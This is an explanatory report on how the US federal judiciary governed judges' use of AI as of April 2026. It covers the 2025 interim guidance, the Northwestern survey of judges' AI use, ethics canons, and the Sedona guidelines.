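# US federal judiciary guidance on judges' use of AI, as of April 2026

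## Who can make AI rules for federal judges

Federal judges in the United States and their staff have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in their work, mostly to search for law and to get through long documents. As of April 2026, no binding national policy governed that use. The only branch-wide document on it was an advisory interim guidance sent to all courts on July 31, 2025. Everything else was up to individual courts and judges. This arrangement follows from how the federal courts govern themselves. Judges' older ethical duties still apply to their work, whatever tools they use.

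### The tools in question

Generative AI is software that produces new content, usually text, in response to a request. *Responsible AI Use for Judges*, a set of voluntary guidelines from Texas Bar Practice, defines it in substantially the same way. A hallucination is false content that such a tool presents as fact, typically a court decision that does not exist or a quotation that no court wrote. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a random-sample survey of federal judges run from Northwestern University (the Northwestern survey), includes one judge's example. After finishing a memo, a law clerk asked an AI tool, out of curiosity, for a memo on the same question. Of the 11 cases in the tool's version, 10 were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used.

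General-purpose tools, such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, take any kind of request. Legal-specific tools, such as CoCounsel and the AI features in the research services Westlaw and Lexis, are built for legal work and usually draw on a database of real decisions. Jaitley and colleagues point out that vendors can use such a database to reduce the risk of fake cases, but that other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a real case held, are harder to remove.

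The survey did not define "AI," and one judge asked whether text prediction would count. Anyone drafting a rule faces the same problem. Depending on who interprets it, a ban on "AI" in a judge's office could cover the suggested next word in an email program or the search box of a database the office has used for years.

### Judges and their chambers

The Northwestern survey drew its sample from 1,738 active judges of four kinds. District judges (630) run the federal trial courts, where they rule on motions, preside at trials and sentence defendants. Court of appeals judges (177) review the work of the trial courts, normally in panels of three. The President appoints both with the Senate's consent, nearly always for life. Magistrate judges (612) work within the district courts on warrants, pretrial disputes and, where the parties consent, whole civil cases. Bankruptcy judges (319) hear bankruptcy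 matters in units of the district courts. Courts appoint magistrate and bankruptcy judges for fixed terms. The count excludes Supreme Court justices and judges on senior status, a kind of semi-retirement in which many still hear cases.

A judge's chambers is the judge's own small office. Its law clerks are lawyers, often only a year or two out of law school, though some are career clerks. They read the parties' briefs, research the law, and commonly write memos for the judge and first drafts of orders and opinions, which the judge then revises and signs. Judicial assistants handle the calendar and correspondence, and interns may help with research. A rule on judges' use of AI that did not cover law clerks would therefore miss much of the research and drafting behind a judge's orders and opinions.

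### What each body can require

The Judicial Conference is the national policymaking body of the federal courts. The Chief Justice presides over it, the other members are judges from around the country, and it meets twice a year. Its general authority over the courts is limited. According to U.S. Courts' *Governance & the Judicial Conference*, the Conference by statute "submits suggestions to the various courts" to promote uniform management and the speedy conduct of business. It has more power over particular subjects. For example, it sets many court fees and decides how many people a bankruptcy judge may employ.

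Much of the Conference's work happens in committees, which study questions, recommend action to the full body and in some areas act themselves. In the spring of 2026, the Committee on Court Administration and Case Management had yet to decide whether to enable generative AI functions in the legal research products that the judiciary buys. The director of the Administrative Office (AO), which runs the courts' shared administration, had raised the question, and the committee would hear from other committees before deciding (Judicial Conference, 2026). Such a purchasing decision can determine which tools judges have available, though it is not a rule of conduct. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues that they wanted to use the AI in Lexis or Westlaw because those services could find real cases, but that this was "not yet allowed."

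The Committee on Codes of Conduct gives ethical advice to judges who ask for it. In the six months before the March 2026 session, it issued 23 private opinions, and its members and staff answered 783 informal requests. A judge unsure whether some use of AI is proper can get an answer from the committee, but a private opinion gives no direction to other judges.

The AO provides legal, financial, technical and management services to the courts and carries out the Conference's policies. In 2025 its director, who answers to the Conference, set up an AI Task Force of judges, court executives, technology staff and chambers staff. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the task force is advisory and that it identifies issues and recommends policies. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' training and research agency, has even less power to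 issue orders. It can offer a course on AI, but judges don't have to take it. The center teaches judges and court staff, studies how the courts operate and makes recommendations to the Conference, according to U.S. Courts' *Judicial Administration*.

Regional bodies have more formal power over judges than either agency. Each regional circuit, the group of districts under one court of appeals, has a judicial council made up of the circuit's chief judge and equal numbers of other circuit and district judges. The council makes "all necessary and appropriate orders" for the administration of justice in its circuit. A statute directs every judge and employee of the circuit to carry out those orders, according to an older Federal Judicial Center chart. A circuit council could probably impose rules on AI accounts, data security or staff training across several states. An order on how a judge should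 reason through a case would be much harder to defend as administration.

The individual courts, which are below the councils, hold most of the practical authority. Each court appoints support staff, supervises spending and manages its records. Its judges decide important policies together, and the chief judge oversees daily administration. The clerk of court, who is the court's chief executive and not a law clerk, manages the computer systems. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of the Western District of Texas, who co-wrote the Northwestern survey, said in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy on AI use.

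### Policy, guidance and house rules

The phrase "AI policy" could describe texts of very different force. A court or judge may depart from a binding national policy only with permission. The limits on chambers staff are binding in this way. A bankruptcy judge is limited to two staff positions, and no judge may employ more than one law clerk in the senior pay grades. When the chief bankruptcy judge of the Eastern District of Oklahoma took on a second district and wanted more help, the Judicial Conference (2025) had to approve exceptions to both limits. The Conference's report uses both "guidelines" and "policies" for these limits, so a document's title is a poor sign of its force, and its verbs are a better one. The Committee on Information Technology approved language for the judiciary's policy manual "requiring" courts to adhere to a standard on managing IT assets, and later did the same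 for security logging. As of April 2026, no equivalent language existed for judges' use of generative AI.

Advisory guidance recommends a course of action but leaves the decision to those who receive it. In August 2025 the Conference's bankruptcy committee sent all bankruptcy judges guidance on assigning certain large and cross-border cases, advising courts to avoid reserving them for a chosen group of judges. The committee planned to keep considering a formal policy. It later discussed the courts' feedback and left the guidance unchanged. The interim guidance on AI is also advisory. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts called its contents "suggestions" and "temporary guideposts," to be used until more permanent guidance and policy were ready. Such advice can still count against a judge later, because a judge who was warned about fake citations will struggle to claim ignorance of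 the risk.

A court's internal policy covers people in that court. It may list the tools staff can use or require permission before they use AI. The court can enforce the policy most easily through things it controls, such as accounts, software and the staff it employs, but it cannot dismiss a life-tenured judge. In the Northwestern survey, one judge allowed AI in chambers with disclosure and permission, "consistent with court policy." Another reported having no access to AI through the district's administrators, which effectively prohibits it for anyone working on court equipment.

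A chambers policy covers only the clerks, assistants and interns in one judge's office, and the judge can change it at any time. Among the judges who responded to Jaitley and colleagues, one treated citing a hallucinated case as grounds for dismissal, while another let clerks use AI in the same way as the judge did. A third had banned generative AI in chambers until testing elsewhere in the judiciary was over and the AO had given "clear directions." The third judge chose to impose that ban without any national requirement to do so, and another judge in the same courthouse could have allowed the same tools.

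Rules for lawyers have had much of the public attention, but they don't govern how judges produce their own opinions. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer or self-represented party who signs a filing vouches for it, and a judge may impose sanctions if it falls short of the rule's requirements. Some judges have added standing orders on AI, which apply to everyone who files in their cases. Proposed Evidence Rule 707 wouldn't cover judges' opinions either, since it would set standards for machine-generated evidence that a party offers at trial without an expert witness. Changing the federal rules is also slow, because a proposal must go from the rules committees to the Judicial Conference, then to the Supreme Court and Congress, while a judge can rewrite a chambers policy in an afternoon.

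### Duties that were already there

All four kinds of judge already shared an ethics code, the Judicial Conference's *Code of Conduct for United States Judges* (2019). The Conference first adopted a version in 1973 and last revised it in March 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. The Code sets out its principles in five canons with commentary.

U.S. Courts' *Ethics Policies* states that federal judges "must abide by" the Code. The Code's own commentary is more qualified, stating that judges "must comply with the law and should comply with this Code" and that the canons are "rules of reason." Circuit councils review misconduct complaints under a 1980 statute, and a violation of the Code may be relevant in those proceedings. Whether discipline should follow depends on factors such as how serious the conduct was, what the judge intended and whether there was a pattern. The Code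 is not meant as a basis for civil suits or prosecutions, and it must not be read to impinge on judges' essential independence in deciding cases.

Under Canon 3A(1), a judge should be faithful to the law and maintain professional competence in it. A judge who relies on a precedent that does not exist has a problem under that canon, whether the precedent was invented by software, a lawyer or a clerk. Under Canon 3B(1), a judge should also be competent in judicial administration and diligent in administrative duties, which arguably requires some understanding of the technology the judge allows in chambers.

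Canon 3 calls for diligence in deciding cases, and Canon 3A(5) adds that a judge should dispose of the court's business promptly. The commentary links promptness to giving judicial duties adequate time and to the parties' right to be heard. An AI tool that summarizes a thousand pages of transcript helps a judge rule sooner, but it works against diligence by making it easier not to read the transcript.

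The Code's confidentiality rules are limited. Canon 4D(5) bars a judge from disclosing or using nonpublic information from judicial work "for any purpose unrelated to the judge's official duties." That wording does not clearly forbid a judge from pasting a sealed filing into a public chatbot to get a summary for a pending case, because the purpose is official, though doing so may be unwise. Canon 3A(6) bars public comment on the merits of pending cases, which has little to do with a private exchange with software. Rules on which tools may receive court documents therefore have to come from outside the Code.

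Outside information raises the hardest question of interpretation. Under Canon 3A(4), judges should not consider communications about a pending case made outside the presence of the parties or their lawyers, apart from listed exceptions. The commentary applies this to communications from law teachers and others not involved in the case. A judge may get written advice from a disinterested expert on the law, but only after telling the parties who the expert is and what the advice concerns, and giving them a chance to object and respond. A judge may consult other judges or the judge's own staff without notifying the parties.

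Canon 3A(4) was written with people in mind, and it does not specify whether a chatbot counts as a research tool or an outside adviser. If it is a research tool, like a treatise or a database, the judge does not have to notify the parties. The case for treating it as an outside adviser is stronger when a judge describes the facts of a pending case and asks who should win, because the parties have no chance to respond to the chatbot's answer. One respondent in the Northwestern survey used no AI tools but received research findings from a spouse who did. If any of those findings concerned a pending case, the spouse's involvement would be a clearer problem under the canon than the use of AI.

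Several provisions of Canon 3 cover a judge's duties regarding staff. Under the commentary to Canon 3A(4), judges should make reasonable efforts to ensure that law clerks follow the limits on outside communications. Under Canon 3B(2), a judge should not direct staff to do anything on the judge's behalf that the Code would bar the judge from doing, so a judge should not have a clerk make a query that the judge may not make. A judge should also take appropriate action on reliable information that an employee has probably breached the separate code for judicial employees (Canon 3B(6)). No canon expressly requires a judge to check a clerk's citations, so that duty has to rest on the competence requirement in Canon 3A(1), because the opinion is the judge's own.

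## What judges told the Northwestern survey about their use of AI

More than 60% of the judges who answered the Northwestern survey had used an AI tool in their judicial work. Fewer than a quarter did so weekly or daily, and very few used AI to write anything filed in a case. The judges answered in December 2025, four months after the AO sent out the interim guidance, but the survey did not include a question about whether they had read it.

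### Who answered, and when

No definitive list of federal judges exists, so Jaitley and colleagues compiled their own list of the 1,738 in active service as of August 2025. They randomly selected about 29% of each type of judge, for a sample of 502. The judges received a notice by email on December 1, 2025, the five-minute questionnaire on December 2, and three reminders before the survey closed on December 19. Of the 502 judges, 112 (22.3%) responded. Four of those responses were emails saying only that the judge did not use AI in their work.

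| Type of judge | Judges who responded | Judges sampled | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 31 | 92 | 33.7% |
| District | 43 | 182 | 23.6% |
| Magistrate | 32 | 177 | 18.1% |
| Court of appeals | 6 | 51 | 11.8% |
| All | 112 | 502 | 22.3% |

The paper's discussion of its limitations swaps the response rates for magistrate and district judges. The head counts confirm the rates in this table.

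Daniel Linna, who led the research with V.S. Subrahmanian, said in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that, to their knowledge, no earlier study of federal judges' AI use had a random sample. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on interviews with 13 state and federal judges in October and November 2025. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, the judges were early adopters who all used generative AI, so the interviews can show how such judges work but not how common they are.

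One of the survey's five authors, Judge Xavier Rodriguez, advocates the use of AI by judges. In *Judging AI* (2025), he described testing an AI document-review platform on the record of a Texas voting-rights trial, including more than 5,000 pages of transcript, and argued that such tools can make judges more efficient. He also co-wrote *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of voluntary guidelines for judges published by the Sedona Conference, the legal research institute that also published the survey. According to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026), he helped found the Judicial AI Consortium, which aims to fill gaps in judges' AI training. His views could have influenced the survey's questions and conclusions but are unlikely to have affected the counts, because only the Northwestern researchers saw the raw responses. The other authors received totals and answers stripped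 of identifying details.

The survey's publication dates can mislead because the judges' answers were more than three months old when it was released. The paper is dated March 26, 2026 on its pages and April 2026 on its cover. The law firm Paul, Weiss, whose associate Harut Minasian co-led the survey, gives the release date as March 30 in *Federal Judges Are Split on AI Use* (2026).

### How often judges used AI, and which tools

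Jaitley and colleagues asked how often judges used each of 12 AI products at work, and classified each judge by the tool that judge used most often. Six judges used a tool daily, 19 weekly, 22 monthly and 22 rarely, while 43 (38.4%) never used any of the 12. The headline figure of 61.6% is the share of judges who used at least one, even rarely. Twenty-five judges used one daily or weekly, which the paper gives as 22.4%.

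| Tool | Judges using it at all (of 112) | Weekly or daily |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI-Assisted or Deep Research | 43 (38.4%) | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 32 (28.6%) | 5 |
| CoCounsel | 23 (20.5%) | 9 |
| Copilot | 17 (15.2%) | 3 |
| Gemini | 17 (15.2%) | 3 |
| Protégé or Lexis+ AI | 9 (8.0%) | 2 |

Few judges used the other six tools. Five had tried Grok, three had tried Perplexity, and Claude and the legal research tool Vincent AI had one user each. Nobody used the legal tools Legora or Harvey, although Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* noted that Harvey had just reached a valuation of $11 billion.

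Judges used legal-specific AI tools more than general-purpose ones, though the difference was mostly in daily use. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 5.4% of judges used a legal-specific tool daily and 0.9% used a general-purpose one, while weekly use was 9.8% for both. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that judges preferred vendors they knew and tools they thought reliable. Judges also didn't all have access to the same tools, which may explain some of the difference.

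Bankruptcy judges were the most frequent users, with 10 of 31 using AI weekly or daily, compared with 7 of 32 magistrate judges and 6 of 43 district judges. Nearly half of the district judges (20) never used it. These groups are too small for firm comparisons. The counts also imply that all six court of appeals judges who responded had used AI at least rarely, but six is too few to represent all 177. Bankruptcy judges were overrepresented, at 28% of respondents and 18% of the population, but weighting each type of judge by its share of the population still leaves overall weekly or daily use at about 22%.

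Few judges used AI often at work, but unfamiliarity with it does not explain why. Of the 108 judges who answered a question about using AI outside work, 41 (38%) did so daily or weekly. One daily user looked up answers to passing questions but wrote, "I do not ever use AI to work on my cases." Still, judges who used AI more in private tended to use it more at work. The association was moderate (Cramér's V of 0.355, on a scale from 0 to 1), with a reported p-value of about four in a million. That p-value is less exact than it looks because the test divided the 108 judges among 25 combinations of answers, some of which must have included very few judges.

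### What judges used AI for

The question about tasks drew 110 answers, and judges could tick as many uses as applied. Legal research was well ahead of everything else.

| Use | Share | Judges (of 110) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct legal research | 30.0% | 33 |
| Review documents | 15.5% | 17 |
| Draft documents not filed in cases | 7.3% | 8 |
| Summarize text or audio | 7.3% | 8 |
| Prepare case timelines | 5.5% | 6 |
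| Edit documents not filed in cases | 4.5% | 5 |
| Inform decisions | 4.5% | 5 |
| Edit documents filed in cases | 2.7% | 3 |
| Draft documents filed in cases | 1.8% | 2 |
| Make decisions | 1.8% | 2 |
| Other | 13.6% | 15 |
| "I don't use AI in my work" | 50.9% | 56 |

These percentages are shares of everyone who answered, including judges who used no AI. Law360 presented the 30% as a share of the judges who use AI, which understates how common legal research is among them. Of the 54 judges who reported any use on this question, 33 (61%) used AI for legal research. Just over half of the 54 (28) selected a single use, and only nine selected four or more.

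The 15 judges who chose "other" often described uses close to those listed. One used AI to summarize large documents, and another consulted it "like a treatise" before starting legal research. Others used it to write speeches or check grammar. The figures for individual tasks may therefore be slightly low if those judges did not also tick the matching box.

Eighteen judges (16.4%) used AI to draft or edit writing of any kind. At most five of them used it on documents filed in cases, a category that covers orders, opinions, judgments and jury instructions, so at least 13 used it only on letters, emails, articles and other unfiled writing.

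The figure for filed documents may also go out of date quickly, given how Rodriguez's own practice has changed. In *Judging AI*, he wrote that he did not use generative AI to draft orders he filed and would not for the time being. Wu (2026) reports in *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* that by April 2026 Rodriguez was sometimes using it to draft a ruling after he had decided the case, in areas of law he knew well.

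The figures on decisions have a similar problem. The paper's combined category of "decision making" covers 10.9% of judges, or 12 people, but it includes preparing questions for a hearing, trial or conference. Five judges used AI to inform decisions and two to make them, so even if no judge ticked both, at least five of the 12 are included only because they used AI to prepare questions. Those questions may well influence a judge, but preparing them with AI is very different from asking it to decide the case.

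Two judges ticked "make decisions", but nobody asked them what they meant. They may have been thinking of rulings, or of scheduling and office matters. The small number also doesn't show that AI stayed out of other judges' rulings, because many of them used it for legal research, which normally feeds into a ruling. In *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, Thomsen (2026) wrote that the vast majority of judges said their AI use doesn't touch their rulings, but those judges had simply left two boxes unticked.

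### Why the survey has two totals for AI use

The paper reports that 61.6% of judges used at least one AI tool in their work and that 51% said they did not use AI in their work. These figures add up to more than 100% because they come from different questions, which 15 judges answered inconsistently. When asked about named products, seven of the 15 said they used a tool rarely, five monthly and three weekly, but all 15 then chose "I don't use AI in my work" on the question about tasks.

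Without those 15, the number of users falls from 69 to 54, or 49% of the judges who answered the question about tasks. About half or about three-fifths of the responding judges used AI, depending on which answer one believes.

Jaitley and colleagues suggest that the 15 forgot to tick a use or used AI so little that they didn't count it. That is plausible for the occasional users but less so for the three who used a tool every week. The wording may also explain the discrepancy. The first question named products, while the second referred only to "AI," which Jaitley and colleagues had deliberately left undefined. A judge who runs a weekly search with Westlaw's AI feature may think of it as using Westlaw. "Work" is also ambiguous, since some judges used ChatGPT for talks or course outlines but not for their cases.

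The missing definition could also have raised the figures. One judge listed WestCheck, a program for checking citations, as an AI use, and another mentioned reading Gemini's answer when it appeared in a Google search. The question about products probably better measures how many judges had tried these tools at work, because it left less to interpretation, while the question about tasks better reflects what judges regarded as using AI in their work.

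### What judges reported about their staff

Judges reported somewhat more AI use by others in their chambers than by themselves. Of the 108 judges who answered, 39.8% (43) said that someone else in chambers used AI for legal research, and 16.7% (18) said that someone else used it for document review. About 45% said that others in chambers did not use AI in their work. LawNext reported the opposite, that judges used AI slightly more than their staff, but its own figures show more non-users among judges than among staff.

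These are percentages of judges, not of law clerks. A judge with three clerks would tick the research box even if only one of them used AI for research, so a chambers staff of several people would tend to show more use than a judge alone, even if each person were equally likely to use AI. The 9.8-point gap in legal research therefore doesn't prove that a typical clerk used AI more than a typical judge did.

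Judges also did not always know whether their staff used AI. "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI," one wrote. Jaitley and colleagues think judges were more likely to miss their staff's AI use than to report use that had not occurred, which would make the true figures higher. Because judges may not know about this use, the survey also can't establish how much AI-drafted text reached them in clerks' memos or draft opinions.

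### How far the answers apply to other judges

For a question that splits judges evenly, the paper gives a margin of error of 9 percentage points at 95% confidence. The standard calculation depends on the share giving an answer (p), the number who responded (n = 112) and the size of the population (N = 1,738):

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

With p at 50%, the margin of error is 9.0 points. The range for the 61.6% who had used an AI tool is about 53% to 70%, so if the respondents were typical, a majority of all active judges had probably used one. The margin is much wider for each type of judge: 14.4 points for district judges, 16.7 for bankruptcy judges, 16.9 for magistrate judges and 39.4 for court of appeals judges.

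The formula works poorly for very rare answers. For the two judges in 110 who used AI to draft filed documents, an exact calculation gives a range of roughly 0.2% to 6.4%. Among 1,738 judges, that could be anywhere from a handful to more than a hundred.

These ranges account only for sampling error, not for the 390 judges in the sample who never replied. The share of AI users in the full sample would be 14% if none of the 390 used AI and 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but it is unclear whether the survey's figure is too high or too low. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, while some users may have preferred not to disclose their use. But the respondents were not all enthusiasts, since 47 were optimistic about AI's potential for the judiciary, 45 were concerned and 16 were neutral.

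Embarrassment may also have led judges to underreport their use of AI. The researchers promised confidentiality, but judges had to give an email address, so their answers were not anonymous to the Northwestern team. Wu recounts that earlier in 2025, two federal judges had corrected rulings that contained AI-generated errors, which they attributed to a clerk and an intern. One respondent wrote that such incidents had stopped them from exploring AI further. A judge who did draft orders with AI had good reason not to report it, so the low figures for filed documents are probably among those most likely to be too low.

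## The interim guidance of July 2025 and the voluntary guidelines before it

The judges who answered the Northwestern survey had one national document on AI to consult, the interim guidance of July 31, 2025. Before that, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (AO) had begun sending courts notices about AI in 2024. According to the AO, these covered the risks AI tools pose for sensitive information, judicial opinions and procurement. The AO also sent background material on AI in litigants' filings and resources on trustworthy AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

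### The AI Task Force

Robert Conrad, a federal trial judge in North Carolina since 2005, became director of the AO in March 2024 and set up the AI Task Force in January 2025. In *Statement of Honorable Robert J. Conrad, Jr* (2025), his testimony to a House appropriations subcommittee that May, he described the task force's job as coordinating the branch's work on AI and balancing efficiency against privacy and security. He said the work was "just getting underway." The guidance went out to the whole judiciary eleven weeks after the testimony.

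In April 2025, Bloomberg Law's *US Courts Cautiously Experiment With AI to Speed Up Their Work* (2025) described the task force as examining whether the courts needed new AI policies at all. Federal appeals judge Sidney Thomas chairs the 24-member group, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Annual Report 2025* says the task force produced the interim guidance while working on policy recommendations for the Judicial Conference. This affects the guidance's authority, because a national policy would normally need the Conference's approval. Conrad's letter to the Senate credits the guidance to the task force and mentions no vote. July 31 also fell between the Conference's March and September sessions, although its Executive Committee can act between them.

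The task force had already existed for months when two federal judges issued error-filled orders in the summer of 2025, so the dates do not support the claim by MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, that the guidance was a response to those orders. The orders do explain how the public learned of the guidance.

### An unpublished text

On October 6, 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the two judges about their orders. Conrad forwarded their replies on October 21 with his own letter on AI in the federal courts, and sent Senator Richard Durbin an identical letter. Grassley's correspondence became public on October 23. A judiciary spokesperson declined to share the guidance itself, according to FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails*.

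The judiciary has not released the text of the interim guidance, and InternetUA still described it as unpublished almost a year after Conrad's letter. Every public statement about its content therefore rests on Conrad's description, two paragraphs in a four-page letter. Conrad gives no definition of AI there and does not say whether the guidance covers AI features in legal research databases or whether it treats judges differently from their staff.

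Conrad was writing to senators who were looking into judicial mistakes, so he had a reason to emphasize the cautious parts of the guidance. He also had good reason to be accurate, since the committee could ask for the guidance itself. His letter is probably reliable about what it covers, but it is poor evidence that the guidance omits something.

FedScoop's article gives no reason for the refusal, which leaves US lawyers with only Conrad's summary. Security might justify withholding some passages, because the guidance covers the security and procurement of AI tools and the courts face frequent cyberattacks. It is harder to see why security would justify withholding all of a document that Conrad called "general" and "non-technical." The judiciary of England and Wales, by contrast, publishes its AI guidance for judges. In October 2025 it replaced a six-month-old version with one that has more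 on hallucinations, bias and confidentiality, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).

### What the verbs require

The guidance is for all federal judges, chambers staff and other judiciary personnel. Conrad described its purpose as allowing the use of AI tools, and experiments with them, while preserving the integrity and independence of the courts. His letter gives these provisions:

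| Subject | Verb in Conrad's letter | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Core judicial functions | Cautions | Against delegating them to AI, including decision-making and adjudication |
| Novel legal questions | Recommends | Extreme caution when using AI to help address them |
| AI output | Recommends | Reviewing and independently verifying all of it |
| Responsibility | Reminds | Users, and those who approve AI use, are accountable for work done with it |
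| Disclosure | Recommends | Considering whether to disclose AI use, to whom, and how that fits with other duties |
| Permitted tasks | Encourages | Courts to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use locally approved tools |

The letter also mentions recommendations on confidentiality, data security and AI education, but gives no details of them.

None of these verbs creates a new duty. A judge who let an AI tool decide a motion would be disregarding a caution and might well be violating older duties, but would not be breaking a national rule on AI. Recommendations to "consider" something are weaker still. A judge who considers disclosing AI use and decides against it has followed the recommendation, as has a court that discusses a list of permitted tasks and then drops the idea.

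The obligation that follows "reminds" is the firmest in the table, because judges were already responsible for the rulings they sign and would remain so if the AO withdrew the guidance. The reminder also covers people who approve the use of AI, which could include a chief judge or clerk of court who clears a tool for staff. Conrad's letter does not explain what accountability would mean for them if someone else misused that tool.

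These verbs are Conrad's, and the guidance itself may use others, such as "should" or even "must" where he used "recommends." A large difference is unlikely, though, because he also called the contents "suggestions." MeriTalk called the guidance "voluntary," a word that does not appear in the letter, and FedScoop called it a "policy," a word Conrad used for what would eventually follow it.

### If a judge ignores the guidance

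Conrad's letter describes no penalty for a judge who ignores the guidance and no system for detecting it. The enforcement powers it discusses are those judges have over lawyers and litigants, such as contempt, sanctions under Rule 11 and referral to state bar authorities. Even for lawyers and litigants, the AO does not systematically track cases involving AI nationally.

Any consequences for a judge would have to come from outside the guidance. If an AI error affects a ruling, a party can ask the judge to correct it or can appeal. Someone could also file a misconduct complaint, but the guidance is unpublished, so the complainant would probably have to rely on Conrad's summary to show that the judge had been warned.

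These remedies depend on somebody noticing a mistake. If a judge copies citations from an AI tool without checking them and they happen to be correct, the judge has ignored the recommendation to verify, but no party has anything to complain about and nobody outside chambers is likely to find out. A binding rule would make the unchecked use itself a violation, though it would be almost as hard to detect.

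If a judge turns a recommendation into an instruction for chambers, law clerks must follow it as a condition of employment, even though it remains only advice for the judge.

### The Sedona guidelines

*Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (the Sedona guidelines) appeared in February 2025, five months before the interim guidance. It is more specific than that guidance and is publicly available. Five judges wrote it with Maura Grossman, a lawyer and research professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo. Two were federal judges, Xavier Rodriguez and Allison Goddard, who is a magistrate judge in the Southern District of California. The other three were Herbert Dixon of the District of Columbia, Scott Schlegel of Louisiana and Samuel Thumma of Arizona.

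The six belonged to a group on AI and the courts within an American Bar Association task force. They addressed the guidelines to judges and staff in state and federal courts, but said the text reflected only the consensus of the group's members, not the view of the association or the Sedona Conference. The guidelines therefore have no official status in any court, though a judge may adopt them as chambers policy on the judge's own authority.

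The main difference from the interim guidance, as Conrad describes it, is that the Sedona guidelines list permitted tasks one by one. Under each of the 14 entries, AI tools "may be used" for a stated purpose, subject to general warnings earlier in the text. These purposes include legal research, summarizing briefs and exhibits, creating timelines, checking whether the parties have misstated the law, and helping to draft routine administrative orders. Some entries have conditions. For example, a tool used for legal research must have been trained on a comprehensive collection of reputable legal authorities. Other entries cover court administration, such as scheduling and workload studies.

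A judge or new law clerk is likely to wonder whether a particular task is suitable for AI, and can check the list to find out. It covers legal research and document review, the two uses that judges most often reported to Jaitley and colleagues. According to Conrad, the interim guidance leaves it to each court to write such a list. If a court never writes one, its judges and clerks have to work out for themselves how the general cautions apply to, for example, a 300-page deposition.

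A list of permitted tasks also goes out of date. For drafting, the Sedona list mentions only routine administrative orders, standard notices and communications, and the editing of draft opinions. By April 2026, Rodriguez's own use of AI for drafting had gone further. The Sedona guidelines do not claim to be exhaustive, and they call for regular updates.

The two documents have similar wording in places. The Sedona guidelines offer "general, non-technical advice," and Conrad wrote that the interim guidance contains "general, non-technical suggestions." Each is also described as not exhaustive. The task force may have borrowed from the Sedona guidelines, though Conrad's letter does not mention them.

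The Sedona guidelines are stricter on verification, however. Under them, a human "must always" verify the accuracy of AI responses, but the guidelines are voluntary. The AO's interim guidance came through official channels, but according to Conrad's letter it only recommends verification. Neither document therefore gave federal judges a binding duty to check AI output.

### Advice or binding rules

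The usual reason for preferring advice to binding rules is judicial independence. A national body that could dictate how judges reach their decisions might also influence the decisions. This is a good objection to a rule on, say, how much weight a judge may give to an AI tool's analysis of a contract. But it is a weak objection to rules that favor neither side in a case, such as a ban on pasting sealed filings into a public chatbot or a requirement that someone in chambers read every cited case before the judge signs an opinion.

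A second reason to prefer advice to rules is that the technology is changing, so a rule naming approved products or permitted tasks could be obsolete within a year. Advice also leaves room for local trials. Paul Drutz-Hannahs, who leads the judiciary's AI pilot work, told FedScoop that the courts' federated structure was a strength because one court could test things that others might then follow. The task force was considering a website where courts could share their uses of AI and their local policies. The argument about changing technology, too, applies more to some provisions than to others, since a duty to verify citations would make sense whichever tool had produced them.

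In California, Judge Brad Hill, chair of the state's judicial AI task force, proposed a rule requiring each court either to ban generative AI or to adopt a policy on its use by December 15, 2025 (*Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work*, 2025). The rule covers court staff, and judges when they do work outside their adjudicative role. A separate standard covers judicial officers, and such standards are recommendations in California. According to *California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges* (Clough, 2025), the state's Judicial Council approved the package on July 18, 13 days before the federal guidance went out.

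New York's courts went further, with an interim policy that was apparently mandatory. The seven-page policy for judges and staff took effect on the day of its release in October 2025 and remained subject to change, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* (2025).

The Judicial Conference has limited general authority, so the federal courts could not simply copy either state's approach. Rules on data and approved software would fit with the Conference's existing information security requirements more easily than rules on legal reasoning would. Non-binding advice is defensible where the guidance concerns how judges think, but the case for a binding minimum is stronger for confidentiality and citation checking.

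A binding rule would not be enough by itself. Rodriguez told Law360 that courts had been "woefully deficient" in vetting AI platforms and training judges to use them. A rule allowing only approved tools would amount to a ban in a court that had approved none. The guidance includes recommendations on AI education, but four months after its distribution, 61.1% of judges in the Northwestern survey said they had not been offered AI training or did not know whether it had been offered, according to Thomsen. Of those who were offered training, 73.8% attended.

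### The promised permanent guidance

The Conference met on September 16, 2025, six weeks after the guidance went out, and adopted no policy on judges' use of AI. The report of that session covers AI mainly in describing the rules committee's work on evidence at trial, including proposed Evidence Rule 707.

AI came up in more committees at the session of March 10, 2026, but the Judicial Conference again adopted no policy on judges' use of it. According to the Conference, the budget committee had discussed the long-term cost of enabling AI tools in the judiciary's legal research contracts, and the technology committee had received an update on AI. The committee on court administration had still not decided whether to turn those tools on. In February the Executive Committee had chosen the branch's priorities for the next two years, including cybersecurity, IT modernization and high standards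 of conduct, but it did not mention AI by name.

The interim guidance was still in place as of April 2026. It was also in place in September, when Thomas spoke about the task force's work after a Conference meeting. The task force had identified more than 60 issues, from information security and ethics training to probation and public defenders, and had made 30 recommendations, including the July 2025 guidance. Thomas expected more within a year, after which the matter would go to the Conference, InternetUA reported.

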